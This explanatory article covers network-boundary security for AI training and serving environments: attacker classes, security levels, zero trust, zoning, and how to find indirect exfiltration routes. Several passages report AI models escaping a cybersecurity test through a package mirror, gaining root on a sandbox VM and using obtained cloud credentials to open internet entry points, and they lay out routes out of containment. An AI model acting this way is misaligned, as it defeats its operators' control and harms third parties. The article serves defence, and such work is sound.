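# Guarding the network boundaries of AI environments: monitoring, intrusion response and security architecture that can change

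## What an AI environment is and where its boundaries run

An AI environment is the set of computers, networks, services and accounts that an organisation uses to train, test, store and run AI models. Its network consists of zones, and a boundary is any point where traffic crosses between zones and the operator can inspect or block it. The perimeter is the outermost boundary, between the organisation's systems and everything outside them. Most methods for guarding these boundaries come from ordinary corporate network security. Many of them carry over unchanged, but some do not, because of what AI machines hold and run.

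### The parts, and what an intruder would want from each

The centre of an AI environment is the training cluster, a large group of accelerators (GPUs and similar machine-learning chips) connected by links fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. During a long run the operators also save checkpoints, snapshots from which training can resume after a failure. The think tank FAI, in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), describes a checkpoint as a portable copy of the model, so a thief need not wait for training to finish. FAI also worries about the management plane, the controllers, firmware and scheduling software that administrators use to run the machines, because an intruder who takes it over can spread across the whole cluster. Other intruders may want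 only the chips, to run their own jobs at the owner's expense.

Finished weights stay in storage until an operator loads them onto serving systems, the machines that process users' requests. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in accelerator memory, describes them as exposed there because they remain unchanged for long periods, often on hardware that the developer rents from a cloud company and does not physically control.

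Serving software is another weak point, because much of it is designed on the assumption that the surrounding network is safe. Ray, a framework for spreading computing jobs over many machines, has a dashboard with no login. Its documentation relies on a firewall to protect it, meaning a filter that passes or drops traffic based on rules about its source, destination and protocol. *InferD* (2026), which presents a decoy for studying attacks on such software, cites a count of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, many of which lack authentication or encryption. The count probably reflects hobbyists and small firms more than large laboratories, but it shows how services end up exposed when operators keep the default settings and don't add a firewall.

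Other machines collect, clean and sort the training data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from aggregators, which makes a stolen copy less valuable. Tampering is a greater worry than theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, counts a model's inputs among the critical assets because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor in it.

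A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted code or models under test. It usually holds little worth stealing, and an intruder would value it mainly as a starting point for reaching other systems. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described giving each run a separate container (a lightweight isolated workspace) with tools such as a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. Controls outside the container governed its network access. The containers fetched software from internal package mirrors, which are local stand-ins for the public software libraries, and some could also read web pages through a central cache. Such a mirror is a shared service that machines in several zones can reach, so whoever controls it has a possible path to all of them.

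Staff laptops and cloud accounts are also part of an AI environment. They hold credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a system), and Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops. Laptops also hold research know-how, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats as worth stealing in its own right. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. Such knowledge is found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A valuable piece of it may be only a couple of lines long, so limiting the volume of outgoing traffic does not protect it.

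Cloud accounts expose their users to other people's mistakes. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that one overlooked endpoint on a cloud AI platform can give an attacker a foothold. It cites researchers at the security firm Wiz, who found flaws in SAP's platform that exposed customers' private AI files.

Intruders seldom start on the system they want. They usually get in through a stolen password or a careless configuration, then move from the first compromised machine to others, which is called lateral movement. Credentials matter even on unimportant machines, because a token on an ordinary laptop may give access to the stored model weights.

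### One user request and one training job

When a customer sends a question to a hosted model, the request first reaches the firewall at the network's perimeter. It then goes to a gateway, a server that accepts requests on behalf of the systems further in, so that outsiders never connect to those systems directly. The gateway runs an identity check, in which it reads the request's credential, looks up the account and works out what that account may do. If the account has permission, the gateway forwards the request across an internal boundary into the serving zone. This boundary is part of the network's segmentation, its division into zones so that entry to one does not give entry to the rest. A serving machine passes the question to the accelerators that hold the weights, and the answer returns by the same route. Each device along the route sends logs and measurements, known as telemetry,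 to the people who monitor the system.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a real company that serves coding models to its own developers from its own cluster. Each developer has a personal token tied to a role. The serving software runs in separate compartments under strict network rules, and both ends of each connection encrypt their traffic and prove their identity to each other (mutual TLS). The company also splits some of its GPUs into hardware partitions, so the last boundary on the route runs through a chip's memory, where there is no firewall. All these measures are necessary because code from several departments ends up in the same GPU memory and the same logs, and because the server may reuse stored work from one request to answer another.

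A training job crosses more boundaries, several of them deep inside the environment. A researcher's laptop connects through a gateway to the research network and submits the job to the cluster. The cluster crosses two more boundaries when it reads from dataset storage and writes checkpoints to weight storage. If the job uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, the cluster must also reach the sandboxes where the model attempts the tasks.

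*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this last stretch at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The training code runs on trusted GPU servers. To create a sandbox, it sends a request to an identity service, which checks the caller's identity and permissions. A scheduler then picks a machine, and an API server (a program that receives and forwards requests in a fixed format) passes the request to it. DeepSeek isolates the trusted servers from the sandboxes at the network level and permits only the API server as a path between them, so every later command also goes through it. Each sandbox has another boundary with the outside world, and the caller sets the rules for that boundary separately for each sandbox. In the paper's example, the sandbox may reach the public library of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript.

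A single job may request 32,000 sandboxes, and one unit of the platform, with about 160 machines, runs up to 380,000 at once. People can't supervise that many by hand, so the operator has to write the rules in advance and let software apply them.

### From one perimeter to zero trust

Corporate defenders traditionally focused mostly on the perimeter, and a user or intruder who got through it could reach a broad range of systems inside. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) found two faults in this design in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first is that nothing hinders lateral movement after the initial breach. The second is that an organisation with remote staff, branch offices and cloud services no longer has a single identifiable perimeter.

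The ideas behind zero trust are older than the term. The US Defense Information Systems Agency and the Department of Defense had already published a strategy called "black core", which moved protection from the perimeter to the individual transaction. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised "de-perimeterisation", the case against trusting a machine because of its place on the network and against relying on one static defence around a large area. John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

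Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for enforcing accurate access decisions, request by request and with the least privilege that will do, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". They set out seven tenets, which in short form run:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource.
2. Secure all communication, whatever network carries it.
3. Grant access to one resource at a time, for one session.
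4. Decide by a policy that weighs present circumstances, such as the user's identity, the state of the device and recent behaviour.
5. Monitor the security of every device that the organisation owns or works with.
6. Authenticate and authorise strictly before access, and keep re-checking afterwards.
7. Collect as much information as possible about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security.

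Three components control access in a zero trust architecture. A policy engine decides whether to allow a request, a policy administrator carries out the decision, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection. Rose and colleagues explain the purpose by comparing the system to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and are then all trusted equally in the boarding area. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the designer should put it close to whatever needs protecting, to keep the area behind it as small as possible. Borchert, Howell and colleagues later published a practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*.

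Zero trust in effect replaces one perimeter with many small ones, though people sometimes take it to mean the end of the perimeter. Every enforcement point is a boundary with a monitor on it, and the seventh tenet depends on what those monitors record. Rose and colleagues observe that most definitions of zero trust still rely on perimeters of some kind, and they expect most organisations to combine zero trust with older perimeter-based security. They also limit the tenets to an organisation's own work and its work with partners, excluding anonymous public users. An AI company can check the state of an employee's laptop before granting access, but it cannot do the same for millions of anonymous chat users, so for them the outer boundary still serves much of its original purpose.

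Internal boundaries are also limited in training clusters. According to FAI, most of a cluster's traffic runs between machines inside it, at volumes that make inline inspection impractical, and the links between accelerators lack points where a defender could inspect or block traffic. In the airport comparison, a training cluster is a very large boarding area that nobody yet knows how to subdivide, so much depends on the boundaries around it.

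### What sets AI environments apart

AI environments differ from other large computing systems with valuable contents in three ways: their most valuable asset is a very large file that is useless until someone loads it, the work requires running untrusted code and processing untrusted data, and the models under test can themselves carry out attacks.

The weights are the main target for theft because they contain the results of everything invested in training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) for someone who already has the weights. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of openly released models,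 potentially without any of the mitigations.

Root certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, and cryptocurrency "cold wallets" can stay off the internet permanently. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts such secrets with model weights, which have almost no use unless they are online for customers to send them requests and researchers to train them further. Encryption protects the stored file, but someone has to decrypt it before the model can run. Frontier weights reach terabytes, which in RAND's view makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. Building on this, the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues places the systems that need direct access to weights in isolated subnetworks called weight enclaves and caps the data that can leave.

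AI training routinely runs untrusted code, because a model learns to program by writing programs and executing them, and nobody reviews them first. *InfiX-V1* (2026), an account of a recent model's training, mentions more than 100,000 sandboxes, each in its own microVM (a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel), with network rules and with credentials kept apart. Stronger isolation means fewer sandboxes fit on a machine. On DeepSeek's platform, one machine can hold up to 3,200 containers, which share the machine's kernel, or up to 800 microVMs. DeepSeek uses both and recommends microVMs for security-sensitive tasks.

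Files that look like plain data can also be dangerous. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), on detecting malicious model files as they run, describes how code inside such a file may open a file of credentials, read it and send the contents to a remote server, or log in to another machine. Training text can also carry attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection of these is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They require the operator to hold outside data in a separate staging area until automated checks and human reviewers have passed it.

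AI models can themselves be attackers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Specialists had anticipated this kind of threat. In 2025, Thiergart urged laboratories to treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat. *AI Security Priorities*, an expert survey by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), ranked threat modelling of AI "self-attacks" on their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the field's most cost-effective priorities.

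It is less clear how far existing defences cover this case. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against hostile states overlap substantially with those against misaligned models, and their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. The overlap is plausible for network controls, since a cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model is sending it. It is weaker for personnel security, because background checks have no counterpart for models. A model being tested also has advantages that no human intruder gets. To measure what the model can do, the operator puts it inside the network, gives it a shell and a package installer, and switches off some of the safeguards that would apply in public use.

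## Deciding which attackers to keep out

Before building a boundary, an organisation has to decide which attackers to keep out, because defences against a foreign intelligence service cost far more and slow research far more than defences against a hobbyist.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND (2024) sorted attackers by their resources: people, skill, time, money and the access they start with. It named the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and each class can do everything that the weaker ones can. The security levels match them, so a system at SL3 should stop OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the full definitions, which come to this:

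| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited training, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
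| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | State agencies on standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The most capable states on their few top-priority operations |

The budgets can mislead because a flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has one pays very little to use it again. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by the price of breaking into it from scratch.

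OC3 includes both outside gangs and insiders. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only partly. The difference matters for network design because a disgruntled researcher is already inside the perimeter that a gang has to cross. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

To work out what each class can do, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine groups:

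- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
- compromising credentials (4)
- breaking the access-control system (4)
- going around that system, for instance through a wrong setting or a forgotten copy of the weights (3)
- attacks specific to AI, such as rebuilding a model from its answers (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- physical access (7)
- supply-chain attacks (3)
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people (5)

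Twelve of the 38 attack methods are physical or human, and an attacker who uses one of them may never have to get past a firewall from outside.

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed with it against an average technology company. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level where attackers had a realistic chance of using the vector it blocks. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defences against these vectors.

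These scores pool the opinions of experts, who mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about state attackers. RAND suspects the scores understate the danger. Many of its national-security interviewees said the vast majority of the high-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What each level requires of the network

The levels are cumulative, and each adds network measures to those below it.

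- **SL1** requires commercial network-security products, regular software updates and multi-factor login, in which users prove their identity in a second way besides a password. Companies get some of this simply by using a large cloud provider.
- **SL2** separates the guest network from the work network, encrypts internal traffic by default and keeps every network device visible. Weights stay on servers, and the operator tracks copies of them across the network.
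- **SL3** makes each device authenticate before it can join the network. The weights sit on dedicated machines, and authorised staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. The operator adds automated anomaly detection, decoy systems and a second independent layer of security.
- **SL4** isolates the weight storage and puts specialised hardware on all its external interfaces, including hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and it wants four independent layers.
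- **SL5** keeps weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use, behind eight independent layers.

RAND also matches each level from SL1 to SL4 with a stage on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's four-stage zero trust scale, so a company at SL4 should have reached the final stage.

Experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and differed only on details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder OC5. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

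The level on the scale that a company should aim for depends on how much harm a theft would do, and RAND leaves that judgement to others. It advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, except that a company in a hurry should start early on measures that take years to build.

### Why know-how is harder to fence in

The 2024 scale covers only model weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended it to research know-how, such as training methods, model designs and techniques for running models cheaply. They kept the five attackers and the nine groups of attack vectors. After consulting 20 experts, they listed 44 vectors, including six new ones such as coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

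Five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the measures for protecting weights. A company can choose separate levels for its weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

A network boundary protects know-how less well than weights, because an operator can confine weights to a few servers, but many researchers need the know-how wherever they work. Experts at the RAND workshop pointed out that an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism, the central component of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Even amateurs can exploit several of the attack vectors, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and careless former staff.

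The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how much information any one person or machine holds. At ISL2, teams do this informally by sharing sensitive work only with other teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, network segmentation and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the most sensitive work moves to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. ISL5 bans remote work, restricts travel and includes on-site living quarters. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the expensive physical measures were worth it, while most experts from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

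Know-how is also harder for a thief to use than stolen weights, which work immediately, because a training method is useful only to someone who can afford to train a model. The main worry is therefore rival developers and states, although a less capable thief could still sell the method to them.

### Anthropic's choice of attackers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a public commitment of this kind in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) applied a standard called ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because the company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

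The standard's definition of "most attackers" includes hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, and insiders whom Anthropic classes as sophisticated or whom a state has compromised.

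Anthropic left out the state programmes and the ten groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This seems sensible, since the choice is based on what a thief could do with the weights. But it assumes that the weights stay with whoever steals them. A state could pass them on or have them stolen in turn, and RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the victims of severe breaches.

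The word "sophisticated" is also misleading, because the standard uses it to describe an insider's access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has no access to them. So a junior engineer who may request an hour on a serving machine is sophisticated, and a skilled hacker in the accounts department is basic. Anthropic introduced the broad exclusion on 14 May 2025. Before then, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

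ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the shared number. RAND's OC3 explicitly includes someone like a senior member of the research team, who would often fall outside ASL-3. Anthropic's rules still require any employee who needs access to the weights to authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

### The dispute over cloud partners

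Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop their own AI models. One critic argued publicly that this breached Anthropic's policy. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, and an executive at a cloud company could in principle order such a team to take the weights. The team would have physical access to the machines, and the critic believed a competent one could then extract the weights. He thought such a theft was unlikely, but objected that Anthropic had promised protection against this class of attacker without making an exception for unlikely cases.

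Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections extend to every cloud environment. Anthropic staff also argued that the critic's scenario was out of scope because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. The critic answered that hardly any reader would take "insider" to include people who work for another company.

A senior Anthropic employee then clarified that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people authorised to access the weights, and he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems" instead. He thought cloud staff who can reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights were in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the decision wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

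That left the technical question of whether the protection works. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that its own operators can't read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in those claims. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access. The public exchange didn't establish whether these controls would stop a partner's own management from getting around them.

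The critic was right that the policy's wording is contradictory. Read literally, it puts a cloud technician both in scope, as part of a possible espionage team, and out of scope, as someone with access to systems that process weights. His claim that the weights are exposed is much less certain. A clearer policy would define attackers by what they can reach, for example "anyone who can touch a machine that holds the weights, whoever employs them".

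Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around a different distinction, between what the company will do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections by itself. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, and it declines to assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

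### Whether a top level is possible

The SL5 draft standard is designed to defend against OC5 attackers. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, because states would then have strong reasons to steal or sabotage its models. Anthropic recommends only about SL4 for the same situation, although it wants protection even against groups backed by top-tier states. By RAND's definitions, SL4 stops most standard state operations, and only SL5 addresses the top-priority ones. Anthropic's recommendation could become stricter, however, because it ties the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime.

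SL5 defences may also arrive too late. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, such systems would exist a year or more before the defences designed for them.

Some security practitioners reject the idea that any defence can be proof against a state. One of them argued in an online debate that nobody can protect a file in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years, whatever measures they take. He also expected companies to refuse the measures. In his experience, organisations ask for the highest assurance, hear what it would require, then build something much weaker and call it equivalent.

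There is evidence for both points. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies. On willingness, Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the productivity lost to isolation and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put little work into the physical security those environments would need.

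The reply to the objection is that security doesn't need to be perfect. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, which allows for some successful attacks. In the same online debate, a proponent gave a more concrete aim, which was that a top-priority Chinese effort should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years.

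The time limit matters to that aim. If a defence has an 80 to 90 percent chance of lasting two years, and the odds stay the same for each later two-year period, its chance of lasting ten years is only 33 to 59 percent. That would be poor protection for a diplomatic secret, but it may be enough for model weights, since a two-year-old model is usually far behind the newest ones.

This seems the better way to think about the top level, but the percentages are guesses. Operations of this kind are rare and secret, so nobody can count how often a given defence has stopped them. A company that aims for SL5 should still plan what it will do if the weights are stolen.

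### Sorting five assets

Suppose a company with 300 staff trains models for drug discovery and sells access to them online. Its newest model has done well enough in tests that it might stand in for scarce expertise in biological weapons. The company could sort its assets like this:

| Asset | Attacker to withstand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An older model, already published | OC2, opportunistic professionals | There is nothing secret to steal, but an altered copy could harm users |
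| Customers' research files | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Extortion gangs and industrial spies could profit from them |
| An unpublished training method | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Rivals would pay for it, and departing staff carry it in their heads |
| Weights of the newest model | OC4, standard state operations | A weapons programme could use them |
| Test sandboxes | OC2 for their contents, OC4 for their connections | They hold little, but they share a package mirror with the training cluster |

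RAND built its scale for model weights, so it fits the other rows only roughly. To protect the training method, the company should spend more on compartments and exit procedures than on firewalls.

The company hasn't matched any asset with OC5, the category for top-priority state operations. Such operations might well succeed against it, and it would do better to declare them out of scope, as Anthropic did with targeted state attacks, than to imply protection it doesn't have. Even SL4 is probably too expensive for the whole network. The company can keep the new weights in one small zone and pay for SL4 only there, rent space from a host that already meets the standard, or decide not to keep such a model.

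A company would most easily get the sandbox row wrong. As long as an intruder could get from a sandbox through the package mirror to the training cluster, which holds the newest model's checkpoints, the sandboxes need the same protection as the weights. Closing that route would cost much less than bringing every sandbox up to SL4.

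## Dividing the network and closing indirect routes

To close the route from its sandboxes to its model weights, the drug-discovery company has to decide which systems to group together, which connections between systems are necessary for its work, and what will block the rest.

### Drawing the zones

A useful starting point comes from scientific supercomputing. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, divided a supercomputer into four zones by function. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, carried the same four over to AI data centres:

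- The computing zone holds the accelerators that train and run models.
- The storage zone holds datasets, checkpoints and finished models.
- The access zone holds the logins, the gateway for users' requests and the machines that exchange data with other organisations.
- The management zone holds the job schedulers, configuration tools and security monitoring.

Guo and Tomlinson consider the access zone more exposed than a supercomputer's, because it handles requests to the models and brings in data from outside. NIST has also published a set of controls for supercomputers, including those that train AI. For this set, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 entries from NIST's general security catalogue.

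Four zones are too few for an AI company, though. A training run and a sandbox for untrusted code both count as computing, but they shouldn't share a zone. The company should sort systems by function, then split any zone where systems need to withstand different attackers or run code that the company trusts to different degrees.

Next comes a list of the flows that the work needs. For the training side of the drug-discovery company, it might look like this:

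| Rule | From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandboxes | Package mirror | Install software |
| 2 | Sandboxes | Log server | Send logs |
| 3 | Training cluster | Sandboxes | Send tasks and collect results |
| 4 | Training cluster | Package mirror | Install software |
| 5 | Training cluster | Weight store | Save and load checkpoints |
| 6 | Package mirror | Internet | Fetch packages that it lacks |

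"From" means the system that opens the connection. The direction matters because a firewall can let replies back in without letting the other side open a connection. Under rule 3, the cluster can collect a sandbox's results, but the sandbox can't open a connection to the cluster.

Six systems could have 30 such one-way connections between them. The company permits the six in the table and blocks the other 24, a policy called deny by default. If the company forgets to permit a connection that the work needs, a job fails and somebody complains. Nobody complains about an unnecessary permission, so the company should build the list from what the jobs require. If it instead recorded a month of traffic and permitted all of it, it would also permit obsolete connections and perhaps an intruder's.

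### Putting the rules out of an intruder's reach

An intruder who gains root (full administrative control) on a machine can delete a rule that the machine's own operating system enforces. The rule should therefore sit on a device that the machine doesn't control and has no credentials for. OpenAI reported an example from July 2026, when a model gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox. The network controls outside that machine still blocked a direct connection to the internet, so the model had to go through a shared service.

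Cloud networks need extra care because their boundaries are settings that anyone with the right credential can change. In the same month, other OpenAI agents created new entry points from the internet using cloud credentials they had obtained. Programs that run on a network should never have permission to reconfigure it.

Storage often has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues explain that the file system on most supercomputers relies on each connected machine to enforce access permissions. A rogue machine that mounts the file system (attaches it as if it were a local disk) therefore has complete control of all the data on it. The machine can also forge traffic on the high-speed network and might gain privileges in other zones. They advise against mounting such a file system outside its security boundary.

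### Five ways to separate systems

| Method | What it stops | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual network | Traffic between zones that share cables and switches | Control of the switches or of the cloud account | Little money, but mistakes are easy |
| Host firewall | Unwanted connections to and from one machine or container | Root on that machine | Upkeep of rules on every machine |
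| Network card that enforces policy | Unwanted connections, even from a machine that an intruder controls | Flaws in the card or control of its management system | Special hardware, with its own software to update |
| Virtual-machine sandbox | Untrusted code taking over the host | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machines | Fewer sandboxes per machine |
| Physical separation | Any attack that needs a network path | Insiders, portable media and tampered equipment | Duplicate equipment and slow transfers |

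Host firewalls are more advanced than their position in the table suggests. According to Cisco (2026), which sells the product, OpenAI chose networking software built on Cilium, an open-source tool that applies rules inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Such a tool can apply different rules to two containers on the same machine, whereas traffic between them might never reach a firewall elsewhere on the network. Code inside a container can't change the rules unless it breaks out and takes over the kernel.

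A policy-enforcing network card, often called a data processing unit or DPU, has its own processor and filters traffic before it leaves the server. Taking over the server doesn't give an intruder control of the card. But FAI points out that the cards and their firmware are more technology the operator has to trust, and that few suppliers make AI-specific hardware, which leaves buyers with little leverage. A flaw in one model of card could also affect every server that uses it. The cards make most sense on machines where the operator expects untrusted code to gain root eventually.

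Virtual-machine sandboxes separate code from its host but don't by themselves restrict where it can connect. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an engineer at OpenAI, argued in a July 2026 talk that microVMs were clearly better for untrusted agent code than containers or gVisor, a layer that handles many of a container's requests so that they don't reach the host's kernel directly. The Stack quoted his warning that models might try to get root simply because they were "overzealous" in trying to help. MicroVMs reduce capacity, as on DeepSeek's platform, and code can still escape from them. Guo and Tomlinson list side channels, through which information leaks between programs that share hardware, and flaws in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

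Host firewalls don't help with the traffic inside a training cluster. The machines there use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the operating system, so the transfer bypasses a firewall in the operating system. The operator can still put a boundary around a block of machines it assigns to one job.

It is usually worth combining two methods that fail for different reasons, such as a virtual-machine sandbox and a network filter outside it. Two filters under the same administrator account give much less protection, because one stolen password opens both. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI adopted the goal that compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to gain internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's higher security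 standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

### OpenAI's research network in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) shows how a large laboratory combined several of these methods two years earlier. Its research clusters ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud under Kubernetes, software that assigns containers to machines. OpenAI wanted to keep unreleased weights and research secrets from leaking, but its researchers also needed to change their experiments quickly.

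When a researcher submitted a job, Kubernetes checked what their role allowed. An admission controller, a program that checks each job before it starts, then limited the container's privileges and network access. Some of the riskier tasks ran under gVisor.

OpenAI blocked outbound traffic by default and kept an allowlist of the outside destinations that jobs could contact. To keep the list short, it used private links, which connect a cluster to a cloud service without going over the internet. It also connected the weight storage this way.

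Anyone who wanted access to the weight storage needed approval from several people through an internal service called AccessManager, and the permission expired unless renewed. The service used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles so that people wouldn't ask for broad ones out of convenience, and humans checked the suggestions. Changes to the infrastructure code also needed more than one approver. An automated system enforced the expected configuration at every change, usually several times a day.

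OpenAI also allowed exceptions, with other controls to compensate, when research needed something the standard rules prohibited. This is realistic for a working laboratory, but exceptions accumulate, and somebody has to remember each of these connections when the network changes.

The larger weakness of any allowlist is that it controls which destinations a job can contact, but not what those destinations can contact in turn. A private link avoids the internet, but the service at the other end may have its own internet access. In its 2026 report, OpenAI acknowledged that blocking direct access was insufficient when jobs could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links that offered "transitive paths" out.

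### Searching for indirect routes

The drug-discovery company's rules have this weakness. None of them lets a sandbox contact the internet or the weight store, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time will find a good reason for each. To see the problem, the company has to treat the rules as a graph, in which every system is a point and every permitted connection is an arrow. It can then search for paths:

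1. Start at the sandboxes and follow every arrow that leaves them. Rule 1 leads to the package mirror and rule 2 to the log server.
2. Follow the arrows from those two systems. None leaves the log server, but rule 6 leads from the mirror to the internet.
3. Report the path: sandboxes → package mirror → internet.

An intruder in a sandbox can use this path by tricking the mirror into forwarding traffic or by taking over the mirror. OpenAI's models escaped through a package mirror in July 2026.

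At this point the weights are at risk, even though no arrow leads from the sandboxes or the mirror to the training cluster. The arrows only show which system opens each connection, and an attack can also travel in the opposite direction. Under rule 4, the training cluster installs software from the mirror and runs it, so an intruder who controls the mirror can plant malicious code in a package and wait for the cluster to fetch it.

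The company should therefore add a reverse arrow wherever a system runs or trusts what it receives. With an arrow from the mirror to the training cluster, the search finds a second path: sandboxes → package mirror → training cluster → weight store. An intruder who took this path could then send the weights out through the mirror, since the cluster can contact the mirror and the mirror can contact the internet.

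Rule 3 needs the same check, because the cluster reads results that untrusted code has produced. If a crafted result can hijack the software that reads it, there is also an arrow straight from the sandboxes to the cluster, which puts the weights two steps from the sandboxes. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that could be compromised this way while processing a model's output.

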